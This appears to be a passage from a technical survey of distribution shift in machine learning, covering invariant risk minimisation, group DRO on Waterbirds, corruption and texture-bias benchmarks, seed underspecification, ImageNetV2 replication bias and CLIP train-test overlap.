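With labelled data from several domains, a developer can check which relations stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a number $Y$ that has one cause, $X_1$, and one effect, $X_2$. $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus random noise, and $X_2$ equals $Y$ plus random noise of variance 1. The variance of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. The best linear predictions of $Y$ are then:

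| Inputs used | Variance 10 | Variance 20 |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| $X_2$ | $0.952\,X_2$ | $0.976\,X_2$ |
| Both | $0.091\,X_1+0.909\,X_2$ | $0.048\,X_1+0.952\,X_2$ |

ERM on the pooled data uses both inputs and gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.94, because $X_2$, the effect of $Y$, predicts $Y$ more precisely than $X_1$, the cause. If an intervention sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000. The prediction from $X_1$ alone is less accurate in training, but the intervention doesn't affect it, and it is the only one whose coefficient is the same in both domains.

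Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this observation into a training method. It looks for a representation $\Phi$ of the input, such as the inner layers of a network, for which one classifier $w$ is the best possible in every training domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\Phi)\;\text{ for every training domain }e$$

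Here $R^{e}$ is again the expected loss in domain $e$, and $w\circ\Phi$ means applying $w$ to the representation $\Phi$. A representation that kept $X_2$ would violate the constraint, because the best coefficients on $X_2$ differ between domains.

The constraint is awkward to enforce, since checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1. They let $\Phi$ output the prediction itself and fix $w$ as multiplication by 1:

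$$\min_{\Phi}\;\sum_{e}\Big[R^{e}(\Phi)+\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^{e}(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

The gradient shows whether scaling all predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in domain $e$. It is zero if neither change would help, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily a nonzero gradient counts.

A predictor that cannot be improved by rescaling may still be improvable in other ways, and Kamath and colleagues show that this difference matters. In their example, shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in every domain, while colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the training domains but only 10% at test. Full IRM ignores colour and has a squared loss of 0.18 at test. ERM, which uses no rescaling penalty, has a loss of 0.28, and a very heavy penalty raises the loss to 0.38. Adding training domains of the same kind does not help. All three predictors give the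 same yes-or-no answers, so their losses differ only because their confidence differs.

### How many training domains are enough?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, when the data and the model are both linear, invariance across the training domains extends to all other domains, provided the training domains are numerous and varied enough. The number of domains required by the proof grows with the dimension of the input, so it would be very large for images, although two or three were enough in their experiments.

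Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found exactly how many training domains invariant risk minimization (IRM) needs in a simple model of the data. Each input mixes invariant features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose average values for each label vary between domains. All the features follow normal distributions, and the developer has unlimited examples from each of $E$ training domains. If the mixing is linear and $E>d_e$ (for example, 101 domains for 100 environmental features), IRM finds the predictor that uses only the invariant features, apart from some degenerate cases. If $E\le d_e$ and the domains' averages are linearly independent, the IRM solution also uses environmental features, which lowers its training loss.

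A small example shows where the threshold comes from. Suppose that token position and image brightness, measured on suitable scales with equal noise, predict pneumonia with strengths 3 and 1 at hospital A and 1 and 3 at hospital B. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has strength 4 at both hospitals, so a classifier that uses the sum satisfies IRM's constraint. Adding a third hospital with strengths 2 and 1 would make this classifier violate the constraint, because the sum has strength 3 there. No other combination of the two features is equally strong at all three hospitals. Each new domain removes one such combination, and with $d_e$ features there are $d_e$ to remove.

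No such counting argument is available when the mixing is non-linear. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend their proof to that case and could not. Rosenfeld and colleagues explain why by constructing a predictor that works well only near the training data. They draw a ball around each training domain's average environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples when there are many such features. Their predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and does what ERM would do outside them, so its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. In a domain far enough from all the training domains, almost every example falls outside the balls, and the predictor is equivalent to ERM. If the environmental correlations there are reversed strongly enough, it can be wrong more than 97% of the time.

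Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that this predictor exists and that the training objective barely penalises it. They do not prove that training a network would lead to it, so IRM might still do better in practice than the theorem suggests. But *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2021) reports something similar in trained networks. On Coloured MNIST, most methods made representations alike across the training domains but not for unseen ones.

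### Shifts with a hidden cause

IRM depends on some relation between input and label staying the same in all domains. An unrecorded confounder, a variable that affects both the input and the label, can remove every such relation from the data. Suppose that weakened immunity changes how lungs look on an X-ray and also makes pneumonia more likely. Among patients with a certain cloudy pattern, 80% of those with weakened immunity have pneumonia, as do 20% of the others. If three quarters of the patients with this pattern at one hospital have weakened immunity, 65% of them have pneumonia. At a hospital where only a quarter do, the figure is 35%. The best diagnosis for the same X-ray therefore changes from pneumonia to no pneumonia, even though the rates for patients with and without weakened immunity are the same at both hospitals.

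*When Shift Happens* (2025) analyses the general case, in which a change in the distribution $P(U)$ of a hidden confounder $U$ can produce covariate shift, label shift and concept shift all at once. $P(X,Y\mid U)$ stays fixed, but nobody can observe it in data without $U$. The paper also reports that models generalise better with an input that carries information about $U$, such as a list of the patient's prescriptions in the hospital example. The link between prescriptions and pneumonia could vary between hospitals, so this input might well look spurious, and a method that keeps only invariant features could discard it.

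In *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, Prashant, Khatami and colleagues give assumptions under which one additional variable is enough to recover the needed information about the confounder, whereas earlier methods required several. This is progress, but somebody still has to find a variable that satisfies the assumptions.

### What a guarantee has to assume

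*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that developers who have labelled source data and unlabelled target data still need some assumption connecting the two. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that no restriction on the class of models and no amount of training data can replace such an assumption, because there is always some way of dividing the inputs into domains that makes generalisation fail for some target.

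One possible assumption is that the features that matter have not changed. Aaronson and colleagues consider models that use at most $k$ of $n$ features, when the true rule also uses at most $k$. With about $(d+k\log n)/\epsilon$ training examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the models on any $k$ features, every such model that fits the training data perfectly will very probably have an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the new distribution. This guarantee requires the features used by the model and by the true rule, taken together, to have the same joint distribution as before. All the other features may change arbitrarily, so the red pixel can turn yellow without harm if neither the model nor the true rule uses it. If the model uses the token and the true rule uses the cloudy patch, the guarantee doesn't apply, because the two no longer occur together. A developer may be able to discover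 which features the model uses, but can't tell from the training data which ones the true rule uses.

Other guarantees restrict how domains can differ. Kamath and colleagues show that two training domains are almost always enough for full IRM to find the right invariances if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels and the probabilities vary analytically from domain to domain. Analytic variation means that the probabilities' behaviour over any small range determines their behaviour everywhere. If the probabilities vary only continuously, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) also needs only two auxiliary domains, for data that follow a causal model, but every source of noise in the model has to shift, and the causal variables have to be observed, so pixels do not qualify. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust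 Domain Generalization* (2025) lets a model output several candidate labels, but its positive result requires each class to follow a normal distribution whose shape is the same in every domain apart from its scale.

Treating the domains themselves as a random sample requires no causal model. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, bound the average error over unseen domains on the assumption that training and test domains are independent draws from one larger population. Their bound adds several terms to the training error, and one of them depends only on the number of training domains $n$ and the chosen confidence:

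$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 90% confidence, $\delta$ is 0.05, and with three training domains this term alone is 235 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points requires about 1,660 domains, regardless of how many examples each one contains.

In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) study how many training domains are needed to find a model whose error is below a threshold in nearly every domain, since a low average error can hide failures in particular domains. They assume that some available model stays below a slightly stricter threshold in every domain. The number needed then depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the largest number of domains such that, for every way of dividing them into two groups, some model does well throughout one group and badly throughout the other. The dimension is small when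 the domains are alike, even if the models are complex, and it is finite whenever the VC dimension is.

Unlike most of the other assumptions, random sampling can be made true. A developer could draw hospitals at random from a national register, instead of using whichever ones offer their data, and the guarantee would then apply to the hospitals on the register. It would not cover a hospital abroad, or the same hospitals after they had all bought new scanners.

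## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts and altered data

Researchers can create a distribution shift on purpose by planting a shortcut in the training data, altering the test images or holding back one kind of example. They then know exactly what changed, unlike a developer who sends a model to a new hospital. If accuracy falls when only the background of a photograph changes, the model must have been using the background. These experiments provide the most direct evidence about which features a network uses, but artificial shifts may be unlike those that occur in practice.

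### How Waterbirds separates birds from backgrounds

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds from two existing collections of photographs. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

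The network that scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group under ERM was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The average is so high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups by their shares of the training data, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare.

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on training details. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, ERM scored only 6.7% in the worst group but 93.8% on average. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) got 74.9% in the worst group from ERM with the same kind of network. A method's reported improvement over ERM is therefore weak evidence for the method unless the ERM baseline was well tuned.

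### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on group $g$ of a network with parameters $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\,\max_g\,L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\,\max_q\,\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$$

The weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the largest possible weighted average puts all the weight on the worst group. The second form leads to a practical algorithm, which repeats three steps:

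1. Draw a training example from a randomly chosen group $g$ and compute its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that example, in proportion to $q_g$.

If the four Waterbirds groups each start with a weight of 0.25, $\eta$ is 0.1, and a waterbird on land has a loss of 2, the weight of its group rises to 0.289 and the other three each fall to 0.237. A group with high losses keeps gaining weight until the network improves on it. An earlier algorithm switched to whichever group was currently worst, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. They prove that their own algorithm converges when the loss is convex, so the proof doesn't cover neural networks.

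With ordinary training settings, group DRO often fails because a large network can memorise all 56 training images of waterbirds on land. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so there is no worst group to prioritise. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both group DRO and ERM, although on Waterbirds group DRO raised it from ERM's 60.0% to 76.9%.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore made memorising harder with a penalty on large parameter values that was 10,000 times the usual strength for Waterbirds. The network could no longer fit every training image, and the objective now determined which ones it got wrong. ERM did poorly on the rare groups, with worst-group accuracy of 35.7% in training and 21.3% at test. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 97.5% in training and 84.6% at test.

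The remaining gap between training and test performance was largest for the smallest group. Adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss reduced this gap. Here $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant chosen by validation. The added term is about eight times larger for the 56 images of waterbirds on land than for the largest group, which has 3,498 images. Worst-group accuracy rose to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

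A simpler method, sampling all four groups equally often, achieved much of this gain. After a wider search over settings, it reached 88.0% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. But on a text task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), and group DRO reached 77.7%.

Group DRO requires the spurious attribute of every training example, whereas invariant risk minimisation requires only the domain each example came from. Group DRO can still help when the attribute labels are somewhat wrong. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" on the celebrity photographs and added four irrelevant attributes, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM. They chose their settings on a balanced validation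 set, which they acknowledge a developer would not normally have.

### Features that a network learns but underuses

A network that fails on waterbirds over land might be unable to recognise the bird, or it might recognise the bird and give more weight to the background. Kirichenko and colleagues separated these possibilities by testing ERM networks on the same birds against plain grey:

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
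|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a waterbird on land could tell the birds apart almost perfectly once the background was gone.

This suggests that retraining only the last layer, which takes little computation, could repair a classifier. The last layer adds up the features that the earlier layers compute, each multiplied by a weight. Kirichenko and colleagues train a network with ERM, keep the earlier layers and fit a new last layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above group DRO, and average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The method needs no group labels for the training set, but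 it fits the new layer on balanced validation images, whereas group DRO uses validation images only to choose settings.

The result complicates Liu and colleagues' single-cause hypothesis, because the network had learned the expected feature on Waterbirds and its failures came mostly from the last layer's weights.

The finding has limits. The Waterbirds networks had already learned from ImageNet, which presumably helped them recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks ignored the bottom half and scored 0% in the worst group. Retraining the last layer fixed this when the bottom half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but helped much less with photographs of cars and trucks. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly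 Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) find that retrained models can remain susceptible to spurious correlations.

A new last layer can only use the features that the earlier layers compute. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports 65.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when group DRO trains only the last layer, compared with the published 91.4% when it trains the whole network. The earlier layers came from a deliberately simple training setup and the evaluation images differed, so the gap is only a rough indication of how much accuracy is lost by training the last layer alone.

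Recent models do better on Waterbirds but don't eliminate the problem. CLIP is a family of models trained on images and their captions, mostly collected from the web. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), a last-layer method using CLIP features reached 88.9% accuracy in the worst group and 92.9% on average. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) tests CLIP with frozen parameters and lets it abstain when its confidence is low. Even when it classified only about 91% of the images, its error rate was 30.6% in the worst group and 12.6% overall.

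### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C changes the appearance of the whole image, whereas Waterbirds changes how familiar features combine. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the dataset, which applies 15 corruptions, including camera noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to measure performance on unfamiliar damage.

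Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a model's error by that of AlexNet, an early deep network. For model $f$ and corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ the error rate at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The benchmark's main score is a network's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, so its errors on corrupted images were about a quarter lower than AlexNet's. On clean images they were 45% lower (23.9% against 43.5%). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better networks had barely improved how well accuracy held up under corruption.

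ImageNet-C is no longer a good test of unfamiliar conditions for models trained on web images, which already include many blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs or breaking it into bent vertical lines. Models with similarly high scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on these images. The best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 people tested in a laboratory, whereas people had beaten models on earlier tests of this kind.

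Li and colleagues treat LAION-C's difficulty as one sign that its images are unfamiliar to the models. Difficulty is weak evidence of this, because they tuned the distortions so that people or a reference model would have to guess at the highest level, and an image can be hard because little of the object remains visible. They also compared image collections using CLIP's features and found that LAION-C was considerably further from a large web dataset than ImageNet-C was.

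### Texture against shape

Images can also be altered so that two features disagree. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with elephant skin. They measured shape bias as follows:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

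Here $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match the object's shape and texture, respectively. Answers that match neither don't count, although many of the images were hard for both people and networks. Shape bias was 95.9% for people and 22.1% for ResNet-50.

Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. It was also more robust than one trained on the originals to nearly all the distortions they tested, though not to blur. They attributed this robustness to its shape-based representation.

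Later measurements by Kirichenko and colleagues cast doubt on that explanation:

| ResNet-50 trained on | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 21.4% | 76.0% | 39.8% |
| Repainted ImageNet | 81.4% | 60.3% | 38.1% |
| Both | 34.7% | 74.6% | 45.7% |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 20.5% | 76.8% | 42.3% |

The network with by far the strongest shape bias did worst on ImageNet-C, and the network with the weakest shape bias did better than the standard network. Training on repainted images probably helps for a reason other than shape bias, such as the greater variety of images.

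Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the original test in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. The borrowed textures included pieces of shape, such as parts of a clock face. They covered the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the image. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much of its accuracy a model kept. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% after a filter smoothed away texture, and 83% after they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept 28%, compared with 76% for people and 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods. They conclude that the older networks relied mainly on local shape.

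That conclusion may be too strong, because the alterations were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues' measurements, at nearly the same settings, show that the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network could therefore keep most of its accuracy after filtering and still depend on the remaining texture.

Studies keep finding that networks prefer texture when an image's shape and texture conflict. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) finds this preference in standard image networks and reports a marked shift towards shape when language guides their training. Researchers dispute whether the preference shows that networks need texture to recognise ordinary objects. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also documents shape leaking into the supposed texture, and *The Shape of Events* (2026) now describes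 its result as a change in preference rather than a reduction in reliance on texture.

### Identical training with different random seeds

In Coloured MNIST, a model fits the training data better by using the shortcut. Other failures arise because different rules fit the training data equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on in-distribution test data.

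Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate per day and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. The values $\beta=0.3$ and $D=10$ give a growth rate of 0.2, as do $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, so both pairs fit early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and under 5% with the second. The forecast a fitting procedure returns depends on the values it starts from.

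D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep learning by training 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with everything identical except the random seed, which determines details such as the starting parameters. They did something similar with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from a much bigger dataset. They then tested all the networks on the severest corruptions in ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets:

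| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks' accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary images, and accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted which networks would do well on pixelated ones. The variation on ObjectNet was small, though larger than chance would explain. The choice of network mattered far more than the seed, since BiT beat ResNet-50 by 36 points on pixelated images.

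Seeds can also affect how much a model relies on social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, with different seeds to judge how similar two sentences are. They had each version compare sentences about occupations with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", then correlated the difference between the two similarity scores with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions did about equally well on the ordinary task. They also found differences between seeds in medical image models, including on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera.

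These results suggest that a spurious correlation in the data does not fully explain a failure, because networks trained on the same data relied on it to different degrees. This is another example of the Rashomon effect. A developer can benefit from these differences only by testing which model performs best under distribution shift.

### From artificial images to re-split driving data

Controlling the data makes these experiments informative but also artificial. *SpurLens* (2025) finds that multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, still do worse on Waterbirds when the bird and background don't match, but cautions that the models may partly be reacting to the odd look of a pasted bird. A method that works on one planted shortcut may also fail on another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares published results and finds that the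 best method on Waterbirds is the second-worst on NICO++, another benchmark with spurious backgrounds.

Instead of pasting images, a researcher can choose which real examples to leave out of training. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) do this for the task of predicting where road users will go next, using about 45,000 traffic scenes from Waymo, the self-driving car company. They score every scene on some property, hold back the scenes at one extreme for testing, and train on the rest.

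They tested four neural networks that use the road map and surrounding traffic, and a naive one that uses only the vehicle's own past movement. Each network proposes six paths, and the error is the distance from the vehicle's true final position to the nearest proposed one. The table shows how much this error changed between familiar and held-out scenes:

| Scenes held out for testing | Naive network | Other four networks |
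|---|---|---|
| Random selection | +1.2% | −0.7% to +1.3% |
| Most irrelevant road users, then deleted from the scene | +12.3% | +21.3% to +27.4% |
| Most safety-relevant | +3.0% | +8.1% to +21.2% |
| Unusual road layouts | −4.6% | +7.6% to +36.6% |

Held-out scenes may be harder as well as less familiar, and the naive network's results help separate the two effects. Its error fell on unusual road layouts, which were mostly long, straight roads, so the movements there were probably no harder to predict. The other networks' errors still rose, which suggests that the unfamiliar surroundings caused the increase. On the safety-relevant scenes, errors may have risen partly because the scenes were harder. The test with irrelevant road users is less natural than the other two because it uses edited scenes.

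Navarro and colleagues also find that robustness depends on the measure used. Wayformer had the smallest position errors, but in 6.1% of randomly selected test scenes it predicted paths that came within 25 centimetres of another road user. AutoBot did so in 1.6% of scenes, yet its overall performance was the least robust to the shifts.

They trained each network only once per benchmark and attribute all the differences to the shift. D'Amour and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because another random seed might have changed some of the smaller differences. Re-splitting is also limited to recorded conditions. Datasets of vehicle paths generally leave out the weather, so this method could not show how a network trained on dry roads would predict traffic in snow.

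## Rebuilt test sets and overlap between training and test data

Researchers can also create a distribution shift unintentionally by collecting a test set a second time. If a benchmark score reflects a general ability, a model should score about the same on a second test set made by the same procedure. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks.

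### The same recipe, lower scores

Recht and colleagues collected new images from the original sources, which were a larger collection called Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and the photo-sharing site Flickr for ImageNet. They restricted the Flickr images to photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. They also repeated the original labelling process. For ImageNet, paid online workers looked at grids of 48 candidate images and selected the ones that showed a given object. The new CIFAR-10 test set contains 2,000 images, and the new ImageNet test set, called ImageNetV2, contains 10,000.

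Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. When a model only had to include the right label among its top five guesses, the best model lost 6 points, which is about as much as the field had gained in five years.

Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the random error is at most about 1 point at 95% confidence. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models lost less. New accuracy rose with old accuracy in nearly a straight line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Each extra point on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. These results are evidence against the worry that the field had overfitted the old test sets after almost a decade of reuse, because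 the newest models came after the most rounds of selection and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues note that the results do not exclude overfitting that inflated every model's score equally.

Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. To test it, they built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of candidates, using different rules about how many workers had to have selected an image:

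| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers selecting each image | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images' shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contain correctly labelled Flickr photographs, yet average accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and the last. This gap is about as large as the whole range of accuracy among the post-AlexNet convolutional networks tested. A detail of data cleaning that few readers of a paper would notice therefore changed accuracy about as much as several years of work on the models.

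### A bias in how the images were matched

ImageNetV2 normally means the first version in the table, because it was supposed to be as hard as the original. Recht and colleagues chose the new images to match the old ones in selection frequency, the share of workers who select an image. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matching failed because each frequency was estimated from only about ten workers.

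They use coins to explain the problem. Suppose some coins are rigged to always land heads and others are fair. Someone who wants fair coins that "match" the rigged ones flips each fair coin ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 passes. Its ten flips look the same as a rigged coin's, but it will land heads only half the time from then on. Most Flickr candidates similarly had low true selection frequencies, so a candidate's high score was often due to chance in which ten workers judged it. The original ImageNet images had already passed an earlier selection, so their high scores were more likely to be accurate.

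Engstrom and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model. Let the true selection frequencies $s$ follow the distribution $p_1(s)=\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)$ for original images and $p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)=\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$ for candidates, with $n$ workers judging each image. The matched images then follow a mixture of the two:

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s)$$

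If $\alpha=\beta=2$ and $n=10$, the second weight is 29%, so the matched set is as hard as one in which 29% of the images came unfiltered from Flickr. With 40 workers the weight falls to 9%, and it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

The real data matched this model's predictions. Recht and colleagues had measured average selection frequencies of 71% for the original images and 73% for the new ones. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the averages were 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder. They also repeated the matching on the earlier data with five workers per image instead of ten, and the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

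They then reweighted ImageNetV2 to match the original's selection frequencies. Using the 40-worker estimates directly reduced the average drop in accuracy from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Estimates from 40 workers are still noisy, so they also modelled the noise, which reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may also be an artefact, because two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original images, while only the later group had approved the new ones.

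The correction also weakens the evidence against overfitting. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that each point gained on the old test set corresponded to 1.13 points on the new one before the correction and 1.01 (± 0.09) after it. With the correction, better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy on the new test set, and the data are compatible with a little overfitting.

The correction shows why the images were harder, but it does not show that the models can cope with harder images, and their sensitivity to that difference is real. In a small CIFAR-10 experiment by Recht and colleagues, people did about equally well on the images that were hardest for models in the old and new test sets.

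A later explanation for the drop is that ImageNet accepts only one label for each photograph. A photograph of a desk may show both a monitor and a keyboard, and a model that names the unlabelled one gets no credit. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models with a measure that considers as many of a model's top guesses as the image has valid labels. With this measure, the gap between the two test sets was much smaller, and they conclude that a substantial part of the drop is an artefact of scoring.

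This is probably right in part, but an estimate that Anzaku and colleagues cite suggests a limit. By that estimate, 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels. If models did equally well on each type of image in both test sets, this difference could lower accuracy by at most 4.4 points. The estimate comes from 1,000 images per test set, so the true difference could be nearly twice as large, or close to zero. The two corrections may also overlap, because workers may be less likely to select an image that shows other objects besides the named one.

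### What counts as new to a model trained on the web

A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to some training data. ImageNet's 1.3 million training images are nearly all photographs, so drawings are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet. Two common test sets of this kind are ImageNet-Sketch, which contains about 50,000 drawings of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions.

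CLIP seemed to have largely solved this problem, but it learned from captioned web images, and the web contains many drawings, including some from the test sets. Training on captions lets CLIP classify a picture without further training by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, correctly classifies 49.4% of ImageNet-Sketch and 73.5% of ImageNet-R.

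Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, while ImageNet's training set contains near-duplicates of 0.04%. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION, and 35% of those that had nothing similar there.

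This correlation does not prove that the duplicates cause the high score, since popular objects may be both easier to recognise and more often copied. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed the similar images and trained CLIP again. They measured the similarity $s(t,x)$ of two images by comparing the numerical representations that an existing CLIP model gives them. For each test image $t$, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every web image $x$ that was more similar still:

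$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\,\in\,\text{ImageNet}}s(t,z)$$

Removing 8.3 million of CLIP's roughly 201 million training images left no web image closer to any ImageNet-Sketch test image than ImageNet's own photographs were. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A conventional model trained on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, would get about 14% on the sketches. Near-duplicates therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

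### Duplicates and domain contamination

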